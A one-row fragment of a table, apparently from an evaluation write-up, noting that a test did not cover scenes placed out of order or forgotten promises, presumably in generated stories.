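| Faults the test didn't cover | Scenes in the wrong order and forgotten promises |
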